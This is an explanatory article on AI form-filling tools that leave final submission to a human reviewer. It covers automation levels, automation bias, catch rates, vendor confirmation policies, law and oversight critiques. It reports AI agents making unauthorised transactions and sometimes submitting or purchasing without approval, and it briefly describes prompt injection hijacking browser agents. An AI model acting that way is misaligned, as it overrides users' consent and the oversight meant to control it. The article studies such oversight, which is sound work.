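# AI form filling with a human decision-maker: why the person submits, and how well the person checks

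## How AI form filling with human submission works

AI form filling uses artificial intelligence to complete a form from existing material, such as payslips, leases, a case file or an earlier application. Older autofill software copies stored values into fields with matching names. Tools built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also read a photographed document, find the line that answers a question on the form, and type into the online form.

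Many of these tools stop before submitting the form. Nava Labs' *Form-Filling Assistant*, for example, fills in benefit applications and leaves a caseworker to review them, add what is missing and submit them. In this no-auto-submit design, the AI may propose or enter values, but only a person can send the form or take the final action. In an auto-submit design, the AI sends the form without a person approving that case.

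The reviewer is the person who checks the AI's work and makes the final decision. This may be the applicant, a caseworker, a doctor checking a drafted prescription, or a programmer checking proposed code. Much of the case for having a reviewer rests on that person noticing the AI's mistakes. How often reviewers notice them depends a good deal on what the software shows them.

### One form from start to finish

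Denise Walker, an invented applicant, sits down with a caseworker to complete a 40-field application for food assistance. She lives with her 9-year-old son and her 20-year-old daughter, who has a job and buys and cooks her own food. The caseworker uploads a monthly payslip, the leases for 2025 and 2026, and notes from an earlier visit, then starts the assistant.

The assistant first pulls names, dates and amounts out of the documents. It then matches each item to a field, which takes interpretation because a payslip, for example, lists gross pay, net pay and a total for the year so far, while the form has a single box for monthly income. For every field it can match, the assistant proposes a value, which has no outside effect until a person accepts it. Where it finds no match, it leaves the field blank and marks the gap. Nava Labs' *How to adapt agentic AI for caseworkers*, a design guide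 from a pilot in California, describes software that asks for missing facts at the start, pauses later only for critical gaps such as a Social Security number, and labels each filled value with its source.

For Walker, the assistant fills 36 fields, 33 of them correctly, and marks three others as gaps. It neither fills nor marks the field for the earnings of any other adult in the household.

The other three are wrong. Monthly income is entered as $1,840 instead of the $1,480 on the payslip, with two digits swapped. Rent is entered as $875, the figure in the 2025 lease, but the form asks for current rent, which is $940 in the 2026 lease. Household size is entered as 2, for Walker and her son, but it should be 3 because the daughter counts too. SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, generally treats people who live together as one household if they buy food and cook together. But under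 the *Household concept* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, people under 22 who live with a parent belong to the parent's household even if they buy and cook separately. The daughter's earnings therefore belong in the field that the assistant left blank.

The caseworker now fills the marked gaps, checks the rest, makes any edits and submits the form. She can find the swapped digits in the income field by comparing it with the payslip. Comparing the rent field with the lease won't reveal the error, because the two match. To find it, she has to check the lease's date and ask whether it is the right document. She can't correct the household size from the documents she uploaded. She needs to know the rule, and to know or ask who else lives at the address. A source label beside each value makes the payslip comparison quick and can show her the lease's date, but it helps little with the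 household size.

### What happens if the person does nothing

Products differ in what happens to those three wrong values if the reviewer does nothing. Some products leave each field empty until the caseworker accepts the suggestion beside it, so if she ignores the $1,840, it never enters the form. Microsoft's *FAQ about form filling assistance* describes a tool of this kind, which discards any suggestion the user doesn't accept.

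A pre-filled form with one submit button works the other way round. All 36 values are already filled in when the caseworker first sees the page. Nothing is sent until she presses submit, but doing so accepts every value she has not changed, including any she never looked at, so the $1,840 goes out unless she acts to reject it.

An AI agent, meaning software that carries out a series of clicks and keystrokes by itself, can instead stop before each action and show an approval prompt, where the caseworker allows or refuses that step. The agent waits until the caseworker answers. On Walker's form this could mean 36 prompts for the values alone, and Nava Labs warn that asking too often leads to "rubber stamping", in which tired caseworkers accept by default. Each approval also covers only the action, so a caseworker can allow the agent to type a 2 into the household field without considering whether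 two people is the right count.

The remaining arrangement is automatic action with a chance to veto. The assistant tells the caseworker that it will submit the form on Friday unless she objects. If she is on leave that week, all three errors go to the agency. However prominent the veto button is, this is auto-submit, because the form can be sent without anyone having approved the case.

Treating silence as consent can be reasonable. Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, has something close to it in its renewal rules, which don't require AI. When an agency can renew someone's coverage from data it already holds, the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) requires it to do so and notify the person, who must report any errors in the notice but need not sign or return it if there are none. CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations, carried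 the same wording when it last checked for updates in August 2026. This default protects people who do not open their post, because they keep their coverage, but it also leaves a wrong figure in the agency's data uncorrected until someone reads the notice closely enough to object. When the agency cannot renew from its own data, it must send a pre-filled form, so the person again has pre-filled values to check.

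### Levels of automation

Engineers had terms for these differences long before language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators, ranked the ways of dividing a task between person and computer on a ten-level scale. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated the scale. The levels in the 2000 version are roughly as follows, with Walker's form alongside.

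| Level | Division of the task | On the benefits form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help | The caseworker types all 40 fields |
| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of options | A list of every amount that might be income |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few | The two likeliest amounts |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option | Acceptance field by field |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval prompt; pre-filled form, taken as a whole |
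| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Automatic submission with a chance to veto |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person | Submission followed by a notice |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person if asked | Submission recorded in a log |
| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person if it decides to | A notice only when the software detects a problem |
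| 10 | The computer decides and acts, ignoring the person | Submission with no notice or appeal |

Some of these placements are approximate. Field-by-field acceptance is partly level 5, since the software does the typing once the caseworker agrees. The Medicaid renewal is closer to level 7 than to level 6, because the agency renews first and hears objections afterwards.

The pre-filled form is hard to classify. The form as a whole belongs at level 5, because nothing is sent until a person acts. But a single field behaves much more like level 6, because the $1,840 goes forward unless the caseworker intervenes before she clicks submit. Two products can therefore both guarantee that a person always submits, yet differ considerably in what that person has to do.

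Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split automation into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. A no-auto-submit design keeps automation low for carrying out the decision but may leave it high for the other three. Walker's three errors all arise before that last step. The software swaps the digits when it reads the payslip, while the errors involving the old lease and the household size come from its analysis of what it has read. The caseworker therefore has formal power over the last step, but she can use it well only by checking the earlier ones.

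The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) rejects the single scale, treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, and argues that designers should seek a high level of both. A form filler can have both. The agent in the Nava Labs guide can complete a whole application, and the caseworker can stop it or take over its browser at any moment. But these controls help only if the caseworker notices that something is wrong.

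### Errors in checking, and how to count them

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated suggestion more weight than the available evidence warrants. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on how people work with automated aids, distinguished two kinds of error it can cause. A commission error is following a wrong prompt without checking it against other available information, or despite contrary indications. The caseworker commits one if she has the payslip open and leaves $1,840 in the income field. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid failed to detect it. The caseworker makes one if she fills the three marked gaps but misses the blank field for other adults' earnings because it is unmarked. Later researchers often use "commission error" more loosely, to mean accepting a wrong suggestion for any reason.

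Two measures describe how well a reviewer does. The catch rate is the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer identifies as wrong. If the caseworker corrects the income but lets the rent and the household size through, her catch rate is one in three. (Identifying an error does not guarantee a good correction. Had she seen that 2 was wrong and typed 4, she would have caught the error and still sent a wrong form.)

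A wrongful change, which some studies call overcorrection, occurs when the reviewer rejects a correct suggestion or replaces it with a wrong value. Suppose the assistant correctly enters Walker's weekly hours as 30, and the caseworker changes them to 25 because she remembers that figure from the earlier visit. She has wrongly changed one of 33 correct suggestions, or about 3%. This offsets the one error she corrected, so the 36 fields still contain three wrong values when she submits. Her acceptance rate, 34 of 36 suggestions, doesn't show whether her two changes were right.

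### Bias, reasonable trust and errors nobody could see

A wrong value on a submitted form does not by itself show automation bias. If the employer had printed the wrong amount on the payslip and the assistant had copied it faithfully, a caseworker with no other record of Walker's pay could not have detected the error. Similarly, if the caseworker sees only the $1,840 on the screen and cannot open the payslip, she cannot detect the swapped digits, and a low catch rate would be due to the screen's design.

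Skitka removed this ambiguity in an experiment with 80 undergraduates. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while responding to gauges and to points on a map, and half of them also had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The participants knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have detected every error. Those with the aid still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one person followed none. On average, they also missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for participants without the aid.

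Participants with the aid underrated it, estimating that its instructions were accurate about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain their misses. Divided attention does not fully explain them either, because participants without an aid had the same joystick task and missed almost nothing. Joystick performance did not differ significantly between the two groups.

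Participants did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for those without it. The gain came entirely from the 88 events on which the aid was right. By subtraction, participants with the aid responded correctly to fewer than six of the other 12, and those without it to nearly all 12. The same person can therefore show both reasonable trust in a reliable tool and automation bias within the same hour. A caseworker who has seen the assistant copy thousands of addresses correctly has good reason to only glance at the next one. Her trust becomes bias when she accepts the number the assistant suggests even though the payslip open in front of her shows a different one.

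Even then, the cause may be hard to establish from the outcome. Alberdi et al. (2009), reviewing explanations for the harmful effects of automation, argue that apparent complacency may often result from complex decision making under uncertainty, and that a person's use of computer help varies with the case, the person's skill and the design of the tool. The caseworker who let $1,840 through would have submitted the same form whether she never looked at the payslip or looked, found the photograph blurred, and took the assistant's reading as the better guess.

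## Reasons given for leaving submission to a person

Software makers and lawmakers have several reasons for leaving submission to a person, and they often don't separate them. The person may catch errors, supply facts the software doesn't have, make sure the applicant wants to apply, and obtain the signature of someone who answers for the contents. A caseworker who submits a form with the wrong income on it has missed an error, but she may still have done the other three. Evidence that reviewers miss most errors would therefore undermine some of these reasons and barely affect others.

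### Five reasons, and what would test them

An error is usually easier to fix before submission than after it. W3C's *Understanding WCAG 2.0* (2010), a commentary on the main guidelines for accessible websites, says the rule on legal and financial forms is meant to help disabled users avoid serious consequences. *Review and Submit*, web guidance from California State University, Northridge, says the need for review depends on whether users can edit the form after submitting it. If they can't, they should have enough time to go over everything first.

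Researchers could test this reason by comparing how much work it takes to correct the same wrong values before and after submission. Walker's old rent takes a minute to fix on the screen, but fixing it later may take a phone call, a new copy of the lease and a corrected payment. If she can reopen the form the next day, the argument is weak. The argument also doesn't show that a person should do the checking, since a program that compared the income field with the payslip before submission would work just as well.

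The person may also know facts that the AI lacks, such as who lives in Walker's flat. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, told developers to have agents "never infer, guess, or fabricate" sensitive data and to use only values that the user has supplied or authorised. A test of this reason would count the fields whose correct value appears in none of the documents and measure how often reviewers supply it. It should also include a version in which the AI asks the person for these facts at the start. If asking "Who else lives with you, and how old are they?" gets the household size right as often as a final review does, the person's knowledge is a reason to interview them, not to leave submission to them.

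Consent is a separate reason for leaving submission to a person. The same guide had agents ask the user immediately before "sending, posting, submitting, or otherwise representing the user to a third party". That would make sense even if every field were right, because a food-assistance application discloses Walker's income to the state and asks for money in her name, and she might prefer not to apply. Researchers could test consent by asking people, after they approve a form, what it contained, who received it and whether they wanted it sent, and by counting how often an agent sends something without approval.

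A low catch rate does little to weaken consent. A caseworker who finds one error in three can still know that the form is a benefits application and that Walker wants it sent. But someone who never saw the household field has agreed to send the form without really agreeing to the 2 entered there. Consent also doesn't always have to come at the end. Under OpenAI's guide, a clear instruction in the original request was enough for uploading files or logging in, but not for submitting.

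Another reason to have a person sign and submit the form is that someone has to answer for its contents, and an agency can hold a person to a declaration in a way that it can't hold software. The strength of this reason depends partly on who is legally required to repay the money or face a penalty when a wrong value is submitted. It also depends on whether that person could have prevented the error and whether being answerable makes them check more carefully.

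The remaining reason is that the person catches the AI's errors. Salesforce, the business-software company, planned confirmation steps for its assistant at "critical junctures for human involvement where AI mistakes could happen". It also gives "send" and "edit" buttons the same colour and font, to reduce the risk of users sending an AI-written email before reading it. This reason depends directly on the catch rate. Researchers can test it by planting known errors, provided they also count the changes that the person makes wrongly and compare the result with what the AI would have sent alone.

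Salesforce also has a commercial motive for leaving submission to a person. It says that failing to win people's trust is one of the greatest risks to AI adoption, and cites a survey in which 63% of workers said human oversight would build their trust. A visible submit button could raise trust whether or not anyone checks the form well, so a vendor's confidence in human review is poor evidence that the review works.

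### What the software makers build

Microsoft's form filling assistance, which discards any suggestion the user doesn't accept, comes close to a pure version of the design. According to Microsoft's *Use Copilot's form fill assistance feature in model-driven apps*, as it stood in May 2026, suggestions appear inside the blank fields of the open tab. An information icon gives the source of each one, such as the clipboard or recently updated records. The user can accept a single suggestion with the Enter key. But an "Accept all suggestions" button accepts every one on the tab at once, which makes the feature work much more like a pre-filled form.

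In an earlier FAQ, Microsoft told users to make sure that suggestions are accurate before accepting them. It also said that it judges the suggestions partly by how often users accept them, so an incorrect income figure counts as a success on that measure if a user accepts it with the rest of the tab without checking.

Browser agents pose a harder problem because they can press the submit button themselves. When OpenAI released its first browser agent in January 2025, its *Operator System Card* listed confirmation prompts before critical actions among the safeguards. By late 2026, the three large makers had adopted different rules. The table draws on OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, updated in November, and on the August versions of Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

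| Agent | When it asks about a form | What it leaves to the person or refuses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cloud browser | Before steps that are difficult to undo or that commit the user to something, such as a payment or a legal obligation | Some final steps, depending on the website |
| Anthropic, Claude in Chrome | Before each action in manual mode; in automatic mode, mainly when a safety check blocks something | Purchases, new accounts, permanent deletions |
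| Google, auto browse | Aims to ask before submitting web forms | May hand over final payments, terms of service and new accounts |

Only Google names web forms in its rule. OpenAI's agent has to judge whether a form creates a commitment, which is easy for a benefits application but harder for a request for a quote. In the November version of its developer guide, OpenAI still advises getting approval before an agent makes changes, and its booking demonstration stops for approval before submission. Google says only that its agent "aims" to ask, and lists a purchase without the user's permission among the mistakes the agent might make. At launch, Google's *The new era of browsing* described pauses for purchases and social media posts.

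Anthropic has moved furthest from asking users for approval, as it had already done in Claude Code, its programming tool. Automatic approval is the default when Claude in Chrome runs as a session of Cowork, the company's agent for general office work. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a classifier, a second program that compares each action with the user's request and blocks what doesn't match. The company's evidence concerns prompt injection, where hidden instructions on a web page hijack the agent. In its current test, of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 5, 3.8% succeeded without added safeguards and none succeeded with them.

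That is good evidence for a different problem from Walker's. Typing $1,840 into the income field matches the request to fill in the form, so a classifier that looks for mismatches would probably not flag it. Anthropic requires Claude to get permission before entering potentially sensitive information in any mode, and a benefits form should trigger that requirement. But the user is then agreeing only to disclose information, and may do so well before the form is complete. If Claude doesn't ask again before submitting, it submits the form without anyone's approval, which makes this auto-submit. Anthropic advises users to supervise closely or return to manual approval when money, messages or important files are at stake.

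The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a written policy on when to pause for approval reduced unauthorised transactions by OpenAI's models. OpenAI tested the models on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and easily confused resources, and measured the rate of unintended outcomes. With the policy, the rate for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra improved much less, from 3.4% to 3.0% overall and from 6.8% to 4.3% on transactions, while its rate of data leaks rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%. OpenAI built these tasks to be difficult, so the rates will overstate how often these problems occur in everyday use. The results support using prompts to protect consent, but they don't measure how carefully people read the prompts.

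### Rules that require or favour a review step

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which W3C publishes, come nearest to a general rule for online forms. Criterion 3.3.4 covers pages that "cause legal commitments or financial transactions for the user to occur", as well as pages that change users' stored data or submit their test answers. A site must meet at least one of three conditions:

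- users can reverse the submission;
- the site checks their entries for errors and lets them make corrections;
- "a mechanism is available for reviewing, confirming, and correcting information before finalizing the submission".

DAISY Consortium's *Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data)* lists the criterion at Level AA, the middle of three levels, in WCAG 2.0 and every later version. The rules under Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act require US federal agencies to meet that level. A stricter criterion, described in W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.6 Error Prevention (All) (Level AAA)*, extends the same choice to every page that requires users to submit information.

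So a website can comply without a review page. Allowing this makes sense if the concern is the trouble caused by a late correction, since a user who can reverse the submission has less need to check it first. It gives weaker protection against Walker's errors. An automatic check for missing digits or letters in a number field would pass $1,840, a plausible monthly wage. The criterion also refers to data "entered by the user", a phrase older than software that can enter the data itself.

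European law is firmer about online orders. Article 11 of the E-Commerce Directive requires sellers to give the customer "appropriate, effective and accessible technical means allowing him to identify and correct input errors" before placing the order. Only businesses can agree to waive this requirement, and contracts made wholly by email are exempt. Member states had to apply the directive by January 2002. The Digital Services Act of 2022 removed several of its articles on online platforms, but not Article 11. Because the article covers only orders, it doesn't apply to benefits applications.

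In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) gives businesses an incentive to let people prevent or correct mistakes. Every state except New York has adopted this model law, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer. Under Section 10, enacted in Arizona as *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's "electronic agent", which can be as simple as a shop's ordering system, can avoid the effect of the mistake if the system "did not provide an opportunity for the prevention or correction of the error". The person must also report the mistake promptly, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and not have benefited from what they received.

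A confirmation screen that lists the whole order provides such an opportunity. Once the seller shows one, the customer can no longer use this section to get out of the order, whether or not they read the screen. The section therefore shifts risk to the person who clicks, regardless of how often people catch errors. It also does little for someone whose own AI makes the mistake, because it protects people from errors they make themselves while using someone else's system. Under section 9 of the same Act, what a person's own software does for them counts as their own action.

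Two further European rules concern the organisation that decides on a case, so they would affect the agency that receives Walker's form more than the caseworker who sends it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by legislation and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

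A token reviewer does not satisfy Article 22. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case (2023), which concerned a German credit agency. It held that an automated credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it, which can apply even when a bank employee takes the final step.

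Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the only one of these rules that mentions automation bias. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. They must enable these overseers to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system. Awareness may do little to reduce this bias, since Skitka's participants knew that their aid could fail and on average still followed most of its wrong instructions.

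Article 14 does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator. Annex III includes software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. A tool that only copies facts from documents into an application may well fall outside these rules, because the Act exempts narrow procedural tasks and lists turning unstructured data into structured data as one.

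### What a signed declaration does

Federal rules for SNAP, the food-assistance programme, require an adult member of the household to certify under penalty of perjury that the information in the application is true. In this case that adult is Walker, who answers for the form even though the caseworker checked its fields.

Signing a form that contains a wrong value is perjury only if Walker knows the value is false, and the programme's own penalties, which begin with a year's disqualification, require intent. The agency can recover an overpayment even when the error was innocent. If it pays Walker too much because the form omitted her daughter's earnings, it can recover the excess as an "inadvertent household error" from anyone who was an adult member of the household at the time, including the daughter, who signed nothing. Households can owe money back even when the agency made the mistake.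 These rules give the agency no claim against the maker of the form filler, and makers prefer to keep it that way. Google, for example, tells users of its browser agent that they are responsible for what it does during a task, "including mistakes and unexpected results".

On the American income tax return, the taxpayer declares that they have "examined this return" and that it is true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge and belief. Someone who signs without looking has therefore made a false declaration, even if every figure is right. Paid preparers sign separately and can face their own penalties, but software does not sign the return.

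In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court refused to excuse a taxpayer who blamed his tax software, because such software is only as good as the information its user puts in. Judges have also been unreceptive to lawyers who signed court filings with citations that an AI had invented. But the reasoning in *Bunney* fits an AI form filler poorly. Walker's caseworker put in a correct payslip, and the software misread it. A court could still find that she should have checked the two numbers against each other, but that would be a different reason from the one in *Bunney*.

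### The moral crumple zone

A signature can therefore allocate liability, but the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raised the question of whether it does so fairly in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In Elish's account, the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, and this protects the system and the company behind it.

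Elish's cases come from accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while a light in the control room seemed to show that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its cooling water. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to do so. All 228 people on board died. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but objects that public accounts focused on those mistakes and neglected the design that made them likely.

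A later case supports her argument but also illustrates the main reply to it. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was therefore at fault, not merely a buffer for the company. The Board also criticised Uber for weak supervision and for doing too little about drivers' growing complacency. A prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

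Form filling seems less unfair than these cases in one respect, because a caseworker is not handling an emergency and can, in principle, spend the afternoon on one application. If the payslip is open beside a field that reads $1,840, it is reasonable to hold her responsible for comparing the two. It is much less reasonable when the screen hides the payslip, when her employer allows two minutes a form, or when the error lies in a household rule that nobody taught her. Walker, who signs, may have understood less of the form than anyone. So the accountability reason holds only where the answerable person had the time, information and authority to prevent the error. Some critics of the crumple-zone argument worry instead that nobody will answer for a machine's mistake. But liability can be shared. A maker or agency could bear the cost of errors that its screen made hard to see, while the applicant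 still answered for deliberate lies.

### Green's critique of human oversight policies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) disputes the argument that a person will catch errors. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that they assume, without testing it, that people can do the overseeing. The evidence he reviewed suggested that people mostly can't, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and struggle to tell the two apart.

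Green also objects that officials who believe a human check makes a doubtful algorithm safe will adopt algorithms they would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who had the final say, as in Elish's cases. On this view, an ineffective review step is worse than none. Green proposes that agencies instead justify using the algorithm at all, show by experiment that any human oversight they rely on works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adoption.

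Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price offer a partial reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They agree that lawmakers too often add a person to an automated system without thinking about how the two will work together. But besides correcting errors, the person may be there to protect the dignity of those affected, take responsibility, justify the outcome or slow the process down. These reasons, like consent, still stand if the person is poor at catching errors. Johann Laux, writing on the EU AI Act in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), proposes keeping human overseers but building distrust of them into the system's design, through measures such as periodic mandates, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons.

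These replies support human oversight in general, but not a policy that relies on a person to catch errors without checking whether the person does. Green's evidence also applies better to some form fields than to others. Much of it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where the official has no correct answer to compare with the machine's. Walker's income is printed on a payslip, so a reviewer will probably do better with it. Her household size depends on a legal rule and on facts outside the documents, so the reviewer's position is much closer to the one Green describes. An agency that followed Green's proposal would have to test its caseworkers on both kinds of field before relying on them.

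## What theory predicts about human checking

If an agency tested its caseworkers, as Green proposes, it would need to know what score is good enough. That depends on how accurate the AI is. A caseworker who improves a mediocre AI's forms can make a very good AI's forms worse, even if she checks them just as carefully.

### The error rate after review

Let e be the chance that the AI gets a field wrong. The reviewer catches a wrong value with probability h, her catch rate, and repairs a caught error correctly with probability r. The chance that a field starts wrong and stays wrong is therefore e(1 − hr). If f is the chance that she makes a correct value wrong, the chance that a field starts right and ends wrong is (1 − e)f. Together these give the error rate after review:

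e(1 − hr) + (1 − e)f

Review lowers the error rate only if ehr, the errors she removes, exceeds (1 − e)f, the errors she adds.

On a 40-field form, an AI that gets 5% of fields wrong makes 2 errors on average. If she catches 60% of them and repairs every error she catches (r = 1), 0.8 remain. If she also spoils 1% of the 38 correct values, she adds 0.38 errors and submits the form with about 1.18.

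Now suppose a better AI gets only 0.5% of fields wrong, or 0.2 errors per form, and she catches 30% of them. That leaves 0.14, but she adds about 0.40 by spoiling 1% of the correct values, for a total of about 0.54. Her review has more than doubled the number of errors. Even if she caught every error the AI made, she would still send out 0.40, twice as many as the AI alone. (The applicant is nonetheless better off than with the first AI, which left 1.18 errors after review.)

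These inputs are illustrative, and real ones can be quite different. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. If every objection had led to a wrongful change, review would have fixed more errors than it introduced only when the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time. But objections don't always lead to changes, and teaching quality is more debatable than the number on a payslip, so f is probably much lower on a benefits form.

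The formula also counts every wrong field equally, although a misspelt street name usually does less harm than a wrong income. In their reviews for fiscal year 2024, state auditors counted a SNAP payment as an error only if it was off by more than $56 (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). To account for differences in harm, an agency can multiply each field's error rate by the harm an error there would do, then add up the results. In the second case, the caseworker removes 0.06 errors per form and adds 0.40, so her review still reduces total harm if the errors she removes are on average at least seven times as harmful as those she adds. If she reviewed only the five fields that determine the payment, she would add about 0.05 errors instead of 0.40.

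The AI cannot know some facts, however accurate it becomes. Chohlas-Wood, who simulated ways of finding errors before SNAP benefits go out, assumes that an AI cannot flag income from a job the applicant never disclosed, because the documents contain no trace of it. Walker's household size is a similar case. In the second worked example, review adds a net 0.34 errors per form, so the caseworker would offset them by supplying one such missing fact on about a third of forms, provided the software had not already asked for it.

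### Why reviewers may catch fewer errors as the AI improves

The second example assumed that the catch rate would halve as errors became rarer. The main evidence for such a fall comes from experiments on visual search. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found it with letters, road hazards, baggage scans and medical images.

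Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, challenged the idea that people fail to see rare targets. They had 20 young adults look for a tool among other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10% of the tools when half the images contained one and 31% when 2% did. Those with it missed 4% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. People often seem to have noticed the tool just after pressing "absent" out of habit.

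This is encouraging for form filling, since a caseworker can edit every field until she submits. But Fleck and Mitroff also thought that rarity was unlikely to explain radiologists' misses, because radiologists take 30 to 90 seconds over an image. Later evidence from a clinic suggests that rarity does contribute. For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms from 50 women with cancer into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, so that about 1% of cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. When six of them read the cases in a laboratory session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

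Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer. They argue that the experts should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real, which would have reduced the effect. The study is still good evidence that the effect occurs in experts doing their normal job.

None of these people checked a form, and comparing a number with a payslip is different from finding a tool in a cluttered picture. It is also unclear whether checking depends on how often the AI makes any error or on how often it makes a particular kind. In a game with 78 illegal items to find, players spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A caseworker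 who corrects swapped digits every day might still overlook a household-size error if she sees only one a year.

### Whether wrongful changes fall too

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity, meaning how well she can tell wrong values from right ones, from her threshold, meaning how much evidence she needs before changing a value that looks slightly odd. Her catch rate can fall because her threshold has risen, even if her sensitivity hasn't changed.

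*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for the best threshold:

best threshold = (chance a value is right ÷ chance it is wrong) × (stakes if it is right ÷ stakes if it is wrong)

The threshold is how many times likelier the evidence must be if a value is wrong than if it is right before the reviewer should change it. The best threshold depends on how often the AI is wrong and on the stakes. When a value is right, the stakes are the benefit of leaving it alone plus the harm of spoiling it. When it is wrong, they are the benefit of catching the error plus the harm of missing it. If the stakes are equal, the best threshold is 19 when the AI gets 5% of fields wrong and 199 when it gets 0.5% wrong. A sensible reviewer should therefore require evidence about ten times as strong before changing the better AI's values, and will catch a smaller share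 of its errors as a result. If the stakes are ten times as high for a wrong value as for a right one, the threshold for the better AI falls to about 20.

People seem to do something like this when targets become rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity raised thresholds a great deal, with no reliable effect on sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high. The shift was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Caseworkers seldom get feedback that quickly, so they may show a weaker effect. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people counted more things as targets as real ones became scarce, which on a form would mean more wrongful changes.

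This matters for the second worked case, which assumed that wrongful changes stayed at 1% while the catch rate halved. The table shows results for the same form under other assumptions. The "more evidence" row uses the standard signal detection model, with bell-shaped distributions and the sensitivity of a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct values.

| Why the catch rate falls from 60% to 30% | Correct values she spoils | Errors on the form after review |
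|---|---|---|
| She notices less but makes as many slips | 1% | 0.54 |
| She skips half the fields | 0.5% | 0.34 |
| She demands more evidence before changing a value | About 0.1% | 0.18 |

Without review, the form has 0.20 errors, so review helps only in the last row, and only slightly. The visual search evidence points towards that row, but some wrongful changes on a form come from typing slips or misremembered facts, which won't necessarily become rarer as the AI improves. An agency that measures only how many errors its caseworkers catch can't tell which row describes it.

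Lapses of attention would put it closer to the middle row. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. It attributes the misses at low prevalence mainly to wandering attention. This differs from the threshold explanation, but both could be true of the same person.

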